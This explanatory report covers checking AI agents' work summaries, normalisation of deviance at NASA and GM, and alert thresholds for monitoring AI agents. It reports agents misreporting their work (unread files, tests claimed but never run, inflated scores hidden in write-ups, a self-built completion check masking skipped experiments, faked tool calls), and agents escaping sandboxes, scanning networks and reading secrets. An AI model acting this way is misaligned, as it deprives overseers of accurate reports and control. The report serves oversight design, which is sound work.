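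A written channel can also be used to check understanding if the incident ticket has a box where the receiver writes what they think is wrong and what they will do by when, and if the ticket stays open until the sender confirms the entry. Staff should use this only for warnings that require action. Engineers who have to restate every routine alert will soon paste in the sender's words, which doesn't show whether they have understood them.

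### Summaries of work that nobody has read

Restatement works because the sender knows what they meant and can tell when the receiver has misunderstood. It also relies on the sender being right about the facts. Staff at AI laboratories increasingly depend on summaries by AI agents, which run experiments or review code for hours and then write a page about it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and nobody is likely to read that much output in full. If a researcher restates a summary and the agent agrees, the researcher has shown that they understood the summary, but the summary may still be wrong about the work.

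Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific articles and found that the models often turned a result about the people studied into a claim about people in general. The models were nearly five times as likely to do this as human summarisers, and asking them to be accurate made the problem worse. They included GPT-4o and others that are now well out of date, so the rates should not be applied to current models, though newer models still misreport their own work.

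Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review folders of files, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws. The files fitted into each model's working memory, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In four-fifths of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, against 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that someone had to look again. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so everyday rates may well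 be lower.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. That is not alarming in itself, because a summary has to leave things out, but some of the individual claims are. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done, which makes such a report especially convincing to a reader who knows the plan.

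*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a better way of training AI. After making little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. After the researchers removed the inflation and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, and Fable's achieved no improvement. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so somebody who checked each sentence against the files might have found nothing wrong.

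Agents also attach real numbers to the wrong experiments. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 research papers, of which 114 failed an integrity check and 68 claimed work that the agents had not completed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measure or experiment. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted at least 87% of such errors.

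### Checking a sample against the records

Laboratories can't check every summary, but they can estimate how often summaries mislead by comparing a random sample with the raw records. The sample has to include summaries that looked fine, because staff who check only the ones that worry them learn how often their suspicions are right, but not how often the other summaries mislead.

For each summary, the checker picks a few claims at random and traces each one to the file or command behind it. For example, the claim "The tests pass" must trace to a command that ran the tests. The checker then reads the log and notes anything a reader would have wanted to know, such as failed runs, repeated runs or tests that the agent switched off. Only this second pass would catch what Epoch found. The first three labels below follow Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

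| Label | What the checker found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record gives this result for this experiment | The summary gives 81.4%, and so does the results file for that run |
| Wrong source | The figure exists but belongs to something else | The 81.4% came from the practice data, not the final test |
| Not found | Nothing in the record supports the claim | "All tests pass", with no test command in the log |
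| Left out | The record contains something important that the summary does not mention | The agent trained the model nine times and reported the best result |

The agent may have calculated a figure without saving it, so "not found" does not prove that it invented the figure. A second person should label some of the same summaries without seeing the first person's answers. If the two often disagree, the labels need better definitions before anyone relies on the totals.

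Summaries that lead to decisions should be checked more often, but the overall error rate then has to be weighted to account for the extra checks. Suppose agents write 500 summaries in a week, and 50 of them help somebody decide whether to continue a run. Staff check 30 of those 50 and find six that mislead, or 20%. They also check 30 of the other 450 and find one, or about 3.3%. Pooling the samples gives 7 in 60, or about 12%, which is too high because summaries used for decisions are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimated 10 misleading summaries among the 50 and 15 among the 450, which is 25 in 500, or 5%. Both group rates are rough. One misleading summary in 30 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 17%, so a laboratory should combine several weeks of checks before deciding that routine summaries are safe. It need not wait to act on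 the 20% rate, because those summaries are already influencing decisions.

AI models can do some of the checking, and they are improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), the best model in July found 99% of the errors in a test set of policy research papers, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. Comparing a summary with a log seems to be harder, although the models tested on it were less capable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model judge claims that simple matching could not settle, then hand-checked 99 of them. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a stronger model, which still accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers as their fixed matching rules did. Of the 85 numbers the rules approved, 78 were correct, but the rules approved only about a quarter of all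 the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. Both models and matching rules are useful for choosing what people should check next, as long as people also check a random sample of what the software has accepted.

The checker must also get the plan and the log from somewhere other than the agent. In one trajectory that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion check from that schedule. The check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, but comparing the runs with the original plan would have exposed the gap. Logs can also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, so checkers should use records from the system that ran the tools and that the agent could not edit.

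## Keeping repeated anomalies from coming to seem normal

People who can correctly restate a warning when they first hear it can still gradually stop treating it as a warning if the same anomaly keeps coming back without doing harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster of 28 January 1986, in which Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven astronauts died.

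The process starts when something happens that the design does not allow for. Engineers analyse it, managers accept it for a stated reason, and nothing bad follows. The next time, people compare what they see with the last case they accepted instead of with the design. Each acceptance can look reasonable to those who make it, even when the series as a whole does not.

### Damage to the seals, flight by flight

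The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and a layer of putty protected the rings from the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings at all. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause serious trouble. In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that the second ring might not work as a backup, and three months later it waived its own rule requiring a backup.

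By then the shuttles were flying, and inspectors were examining the boosters that ships recovered from the sea. The table follows four of their findings, and its last column is an interpretation.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why managers accepted it | What became normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty | Some damage to a first ring |
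| 41-B, February 1984 | Damage to first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in several joints and, for the first time, heated a second ring | The exposure was short, and there was a second ring | Gas getting past a first ring |
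| 51-B, April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | A weak leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and technicians would now use a stronger one | A failed first ring, given a better leak test |

The safety margin in 1984 was the difference between 0.095 and 0.090 inches, a little over 5%. A year later, the 51-B ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that this should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints too. Mulloy answered that the 51-B ring had never sealed, and the calculation was for a ring that did.

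Mulloy also told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. In a later test, a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and he compared that with the 0.053 inches lost on STS-2, the worst erosion anyone had seen in a joint between segments. The arithmetic is roughly right, but he was treating the worst damage so far as the worst possible.

The leak test made the damage more common. Technicians pumped air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas reach the rings. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. When a problem occurs on nearly nine flights in ten and has never killed anyone, people can easily come to see it as normal.

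Some engineers disagreed. On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history. They called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

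After the 51-B inspection, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which obliged him to address the problem before every flight. He waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the officials above him in the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system showed the problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

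### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest earlier launch was 51-C, whose rings had been at 53°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida and advised them not to launch below 53°F.

Boisjoly argued that cold rubber springs back too slowly to fill a joint as it opens. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 75°F had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness".

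Mulloy did not think the data changed the case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching.

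A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had instead tried to prove to NASA that it wasn't, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that this standard was strange. Five of the seals held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

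Mulloy's testimony helps explain how the burden of proof was reversed. NASA had flown 24 times without a minimum temperature for the joints, so he saw Thiokol as proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, one that might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Launching had become the established practice, so the people who wanted to stop had to justify doing so.

Not everyone who took part agrees that the burden of proof shifted. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in a paper defending the engineers, quote Russell's view that the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review. But Lund also described a reversal, though he had less reason to do so than Boisjoly because it made his own change of mind look worse.

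### What the damaged flights could not show

Before the Challenger accident, inspectors had found heat damage or escaped gas in the joints between booster segments on seven flights. A plot of the damage on these flights against temperature shows little pattern. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three affected O-rings, the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the flights in between had one each. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints this plot beside one that includes the flights without damage. People had left those out because they thought flights without damage were irrelevant to the effect of temperature.

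The undamaged flights provide most of the information, because they were all warm. The first row below uses the Rogers Commission's count. The second uses only the 15 flights in the Commission's records after technicians raised the leak-test pressure in these joints to 200 pounds, since the stronger test might otherwise explain the damage.

| Flights with damage in the joints between segments | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
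|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 flights after the change in leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

One warm flight's boosters sank, so inspectors could check the boosters from only 23 flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of those flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. The same calculation for the 15 later flights gives about 1 in 90. Both figures slightly overstate the strength of the pattern, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after looking at the results, but the leak test does not account for the pattern.

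Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used data from the 23 flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The first figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated to 22°F below the coldest of those flights.

Even an estimated 13% risk would not have met the standard that Lund thought he faced, because an engineer citing it would have had to admit that the launch would probably succeed. The 24 safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.95²⁴). None of the 24 had launched at a temperature anywhere near 31°F.

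### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, who later criticised the Columbia slide, blamed the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts they sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and Tufte argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing one that did.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it. They had ring temperatures for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other information, and received none of it. (This sits awkwardly with Dalal and his co-authors' statement that the plot of seven damaged flights played an important part in the discussion.)

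They also say that Tufte misunderstood what the engineers feared. His graph combines every kind of damage into one score, whereas the engineers worried mainly about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. Their two flights differed on that measure. At 53°F the gas had left coal-black grease around 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another. At 75°F the grease was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. Someone at the meeting nevertheless used the warm flight as a counterexample, since gas had got through on both.

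Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about missing data is convincing. It excuses the engineers for not drawing the graph that night, but not Thiokol and NASA, which had a year after 51-C to work out the temperatures. The paper's further objection, that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, matters less because the Commission lists joint temperatures for every flight and they show the same pattern.

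NASA might also have given a graph little weight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Misjudgement or a knowing risk

Vaughan started out looking for misconduct. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she used rule-breaking as her test and began with the violations the Commission had listed. But she concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

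The opposing view is that the managers knew the danger and took a chance to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account contradicts only the first of these accusations, that they had known.

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy told the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the two-hour argument about whether the boosters were safe. The call fits both views, because the omission looks like concealment but Mulloy also had a bureaucratic explanation for it. He had to report the weather because it was outside a written launch guideline, while the rings broke no written limit and managers at his level had settled the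 matter.

Records from before the accident are better evidence than testimony given after it. The Rogers Commission concluded from letters written at the time, as well as from testimony, that Marshall's booster managers believed they had ample margin. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. But a Thiokol review in February 1985 dealt with the gas leaks in two words, "accept risk". Marshall also broke a rule by not reporting the launch constraint to the next level up. Two officials told investigators that NASA had waived the requirement for a backup seal so that the next shuttle could fly, but the man who signed the waiver denied this.

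Normalisation is the better explanation for the years up to 1984, when there was a plausible reason not to worry about each new finding. It explains less after August 1985, because by then headquarters had the history and chose to fly during the redesign. It explains the night before the launch least well, since nobody had accepted a launch at 31°F before. Boisjoly felt pressure that evening to launch, while Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Even if nobody knowingly gambled, pressure could have affected the decision by making managers readier to believe a reassuring explanation.

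### Applying the idea to AI laboratories

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies also risk coming to see repeated anomalies as normal. It names four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't pass between departments, and overseers who lose their independence.

They mostly document that these conditions exist. Safety researchers have resigned publicly, saying that products came first, and companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. They argue for the drift itself largely by analogy, writing, for example, that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to NASA's. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018 and are about AI races or future risks, so these works aren't evidence of what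 happens in a release meeting today.

There is no evidence of a case like the O-rings, in which staff at a laboratory see the same anomaly repeatedly and tolerate more each time. The Hugging Face breach, which Barkett and colleagues cite, shows only that agents escaped. OpenAI's decision a week earlier to resume its tests could be such a case, but only if whoever approved it knew of the earlier sightings and found them reassuring. Nobody has shown that.

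Barkett and colleagues concede much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also acknowledge that inspectors could measure erosion on an O-ring, while an AI model's odd behaviour is often hard to tell from its ordinary behaviour, and that AI companies talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. A booster's design also stayed much the same from flight to flight, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Staff may therefore see an anomaly too few times to grow used to it, but a clean record with one model is also weaker evidence about the next.

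They propose testing what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings; if standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive. The test is worth doing, but a rival's release often brings safety findings with it, so the two triggers will be hard to separate. A laboratory's own anomaly log would be a better source, because it would show whether staff raised a limit after something exceeded it.

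*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on more disasters and on some documented failures of automated systems. One is a health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs because its developers used past spending as a stand-in for illness. That measure was a bad choice from the beginning, so the case doesn't show a standard slipping. The paper is more useful on remedies. It distinguishes the freedom to raise a concern, which is all Thiokol's engineers had, from working in an organisation that has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive.

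### Making an acceptance run out

Organisations can't fix every anomaly before carrying on, so they need a way to accept one temporarily. The simplest way is to give each acceptance an expiry date, or a maximum number of runs, after which the activity stops unless somebody renews it. Whoever asks for a renewal should have to present something new, such as a test result or an explanation of the cause that has survived an attempt to disprove it. It should not be enough that nothing has gone wrong since the last acceptance.

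Mulloy's launch constraint worked much like a risk acceptance that expired before every flight. It achieved nothing, because the same man imposed, reviewed and waived it, and no particular finding would have obliged him to stop waiving it. Thiokol also asked to close the problem, and Russell recalled that Marshall wanted old problems off its list, especially those open for six months or more. An organisation that sets expiry dates on acceptances must therefore also rule that only a verified fix closes an anomaly, however long it has been open.

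An organisation can help keep repeated anomalies from seeming normal by setting limits in advance. The limits should cover conditions as well as damage, and the organisation should specify what happens when one is exceeded. Thiokol had a damage limit of 0.090 inches, but when a ring lost 0.171 inches, the company explained the damage and flights continued. Nobody set a temperature limit. If NASA had ruled after 51-C that no shuttle would launch below 53°F without new tests, Mulloy would have had to ask for an exception on 27 January. Only one of the 24 earlier launches had been colder than 57°F, so the rule would seldom have delayed a flight.

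Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice already used at software companies, where managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate in a service. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once the service has used up its budget, engineers can hold back new features. Executives can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. It helps that downtime is easy to count and loses companies money, neither of which is true of most odd behaviour in an AI model.

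In a fresh review, people who took no part in accepting the anomaly before decide whether to accept it again. They should see the raw evidence before they read the earlier reasons, or they will tend to start from the last acceptance. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. Appointing a colleague to argue the other side is a poor substitute for fresh review. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which such devil's advocates had little effect when the others knew they were playing a role.

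An invented record for an AI laboratory could combine all three safeguards:

In 3 of 1,000 test runs, an agent wrote files outside its own folder. This anomaly is accepted for now because the files are remains of failed downloads and no other agent has opened one. The test stops the same day if the anomaly occurs in 10 of any 1,000 runs or if another agent opens even one of the files. The acceptance applies only to this model and this test, and it expires on 30 June or after 5,000 more runs, whichever comes first. An engineer from another team then decides whether to renew it, after reading the logs first and the reason for acceptance second.

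Nobody has tested this combination in a trial, and the argument for it is based mainly on how the alternatives failed at NASA. It also takes time, so if an organisation requires such a record for every anomaly, reviewers will soon renew the records without reading them. It makes most sense for anomalies that contradict an assumption the design depends on, such as gas reaching an O-ring or a message passing between agents that are supposed to be isolated.

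## Setting alert thresholds and naming who must act

A limit on odd behaviour, such as ten stray files in 1,000 test runs, is useful only if somebody acts when an agent exceeds it. An organisation with thousands of runs needs software to detect this, and most of the alerts may be false. The people on duty therefore need to know how likely harm must be before they stop the work, and which of them must stop it.

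### Why people stop responding

Suppose an AI laboratory runs 10,000 agents a day, and five of the runs are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 4.5 dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones (1% of 9,995). That makes about 104 alerts, of which 4.3% are real, a share called the positive predictive value.

The monitor is fairly accurate, but dangerous runs are so rare that wrongly flagging 1% of harmless runs produces 20 false alerts for every dangerous run. Catching 99% of dangerous runs instead of 90% would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 4.3% to 4.7%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1% would raise that share to 31%.

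Even when only 4.3% of alerts are real, a run that triggers one is 86 times as likely to be dangerous as a run picked at random. But the person on duty sees 22 false alarms for every real one. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, students did a task while alarms went off that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. If on-call staff did the same with the monitor's alerts, and couldn't tell which were real, they would respond to a real one about once every five days.

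Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In the intensive care unit, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition required no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% required none. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Nurses with many alarms may also have had more to do, which could explain some of the delay.

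Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined workload separately in a study of 112 primary care clinicians who received reminders from an electronic records system. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no effect of workload by itself, and clinicians did not gradually lose interest in a newly introduced alert. This suggests that repetition accounts for much of the problem, which is encouraging because repeated false alerts often have one cause that somebody can fix. If 60 of the laboratory's 100 daily false alarms came from one misread download script, correcting how the monitor treats that script would raise the share of real alerts from 4% to 10%.

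### When an alert justifies a pause

An alert that indicates only a 4% chance of a problem may still justify a pause, depending on the losses the pause would cause and the harm it would prevent.

Let *p* be the chance that a run will cause harm if it continues, *L* the loss that a pause would avoid, and *C* the cost of pausing. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while pausing costs *C* whether or not the alert is real. Pausing is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

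*p* > *C* / *L*

Weather forecasters use the same rule, which they call the cost-loss model, to advise on decisions such as whether to grit a road. If a pause costs $200,000 and an incident costs $20 million, the threshold is a 1% chance of an incident. When an alert has a 4.3% chance of being followed by an incident, the expected loss is about $860,000, more than four times the cost of pausing, so staff should pause even though the alert is probably false.

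The 4.3% is the chance that the run is dangerous, but the rule depends on the chance that it will cause harm. The two are equal only if every dangerous run causes an incident when nobody intervenes. If one in ten does, the chance of harm is 0.43%, and the alert no longer justifies a pause. With these costs, a pause is justified only if at least about 23% of dangerous runs would cause an incident. A laboratory that knows its monitor's error rates still has to estimate how often the detected behaviour leads to harm.

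The average can also mislead if the monitor scores its alerts. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring alerts each day include four real ones. The other 84 then include an average of half a real alert a day, so each has about a 0.6% chance of being real. Staff should pause for the top 20, but the other alerts fall below the threshold even if every dangerous run causes an incident.

### Uncertain losses and too few people

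Nobody knows in advance what an incident will cost, so the threshold should be based on the average cost rather than the typical one. Suppose that 95% of incidents cost $5 million and 5% cost $300 million. The average is about $20 million, three-quarters of which comes from the rare disasters. Someone who used the typical $5 million would set the threshold at 4% instead of 1%, and the original alert would only just justify a pause.

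If staff cannot estimate even a rough average loss, they can calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a pause. At a 4.3% chance of harm, a $200,000 pause is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss of more than about $4.6 million. It is often easier to judge whether an incident would cost more than that than to estimate its cost. The loss should include harm to outsiders, such as a company that the laboratory's agents break into. A laboratory that counts only its own repairs and legal bills will set its threshold too high.

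The rule also treats each alert in isolation. If checking an alert takes half an hour, 104 alerts take 52 hours, a full day's work for six or seven people. A team that had time for only 40 and checked them in order of arrival would reach fewer than two of the 4.5 real ones. If it started with the highest scores from the example above, it would reach about four.

A quicker check can come before the pause. Suppose a reviewer, or a different monitor, forwards 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 14 alerts a day, of which 29% are real. The table compares the daily cost of three policies, excluding the cost of the checks.

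| Policy | Pauses a day | Dangerous runs that continue | Daily cost if all of those cause an incident | Daily cost if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 5 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Pause on every alert | 104 | 0.5 | $31 million | $22 million |
| Pause if the alert survives a check | 14 | 0.95 | $22 million | $4.7 million |

The check costs less than the other policies in both cases, even though it lets through nearly twice as many dangerous runs as pausing on every alert. If only one dangerous run in ten causes an incident, pausing on every alert is worse than having no monitor.

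These savings assume that the check makes different mistakes from the monitor and finishes before the harm occurs. Different mistakes are unlikely if both read the same agent's account of what it is doing. When a run can be suspended for ten minutes with little loss, staff should suspend it first and check afterwards. The $200,000 figure is for losing a run's progress or delaying a project, and a short suspension may cost almost nothing.

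### General Motors calls stalling an inconvenience

At General Motors, engineers and managers misjudged the size of the loss at the start, and nobody corrected the mistake for years. In the early 2000s GM fitted a weak ignition switch to the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power-assisted brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

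GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken until February 2014 to begin recalling the cars. In his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014), he found that staff had known about the stalling since before the Cobalt went on sale, but had classed it as a "customer convenience" issue. They thought the driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. The engineers working on the problem did not realise that turning the key also switched off the airbags, although others at GM had designed the cars that way.

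The label determined how quickly people worked and who decided. A safety defect would have gone to the people responsible for recalls, and cost was not supposed to settle the matter. An inconvenience stayed with product engineers and committees, who needed a business case for fixing it. They closed their first inquiry in 2005 without a fix because the solutions took too long and cost too much. An internal email from that September, which congressional investigators later released, estimated that a better switch would add about 90 cents to the cost of each car and save 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. In terms of the stopping rule, *L* included the price of some warranty repairs but not the deaths.

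GM didn't change the label when later evidence arrived. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash wrote that the key seemed to have moved out of the run position and that the airbags had not inflated. GM had his report on file for years before its investigators used it. They also struggled to see why the fault affected only older cars, because the engineer responsible for the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number.

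Many people at GM did raise the problem. Valukas repeatedly heard from witnesses who had proposed solutions that went no further than a committee. He wrote that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable". Mary Barra, who became chief executive shortly before the recall, described the "GM nod" to him, in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else.

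GM's board commissioned the report, which found that the most senior executives had not known about the defect, so its account of who was to blame deserves some caution. Its account of the label is easier to trust because it rests largely on documents from the time. The compensation fund that GM set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Ending a meeting with a written decision that names one person and a deadline can help prevent everyone from agreeing to a plan that nobody carries out. "The group agreed to look at a new key" commits nobody, but others can check on Friday afternoon whether someone has followed through on "By noon on Friday the head of small-car engineering will order the new key or write down why not." One person should also be responsible for the severity label given to a problem. Someone outside the team that applied the label should be able to raise the severity,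 and any report of a death or injury should automatically trigger a review.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI already had an incident plan when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a plan in which staff assess whether an event is an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The published description doesn't name those teams or give anyone a deadline for stopping a run.

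In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it was developing severity triggers, which list the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each level of severity requires. Its examples were attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and circumvention of another company's security. Such a list directly addresses GM's problem. If agents left one another messages, staff would have to escalate it even if whoever noticed thought it was only a curiosity.

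OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, contact affected outsiders, and approve a restart. Clarifying who may approve a restart matters because OpenAI has never said who approved the one on 7 July. In the August document, OpenAI promised to name the teams more specifically but did not say who would make any of these decisions.

The most concrete change is that OpenAI set time limits for responding to alerts. Its monitors check agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working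 on a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered.

This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The stopping rule supports the reversal because a pause usually does far less harm than a serious incident, so staff who are still unsure after half an hour should normally pause. On 19 July, agents read secrets stored on OpenAI's systems two hours and 40 minutes after an alert. If that alert had paged staff promptly, the new rule would have stopped the runs before the agents read the secrets.

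OpenAI should define a "false positive" as an alert for behaviour that did not happen, because staff can usually establish what an agent did in half an hour but may need days to work out what it could lead to. The alert of 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but on-call staff judged that the run could continue. Under this definition, the rule would have required a pause that day. If staff may also call an alert false when they think the behaviour harmless, they could make the same decision again.

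The rule could also wear people out. OpenAI has not published how many severe alerts its monitors raise or what share are real. If staff received 104 pages a day, they would have to investigate each one in a hurry and could avoid a pause only by dismissing the alert. Restricting pages to the most severe alerts should help, but if a monitor underrates a serious problem, the 30-minute limit would not apply. "Expected to pause" is also weaker than "must pause". To judge whether the rule works, outsiders would need to know how often staff missed the deadline and let the run continue.

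### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had a very different threshold for telling the police about a dangerous user. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The conversations included scenarios involving gun violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the town's secondary school.

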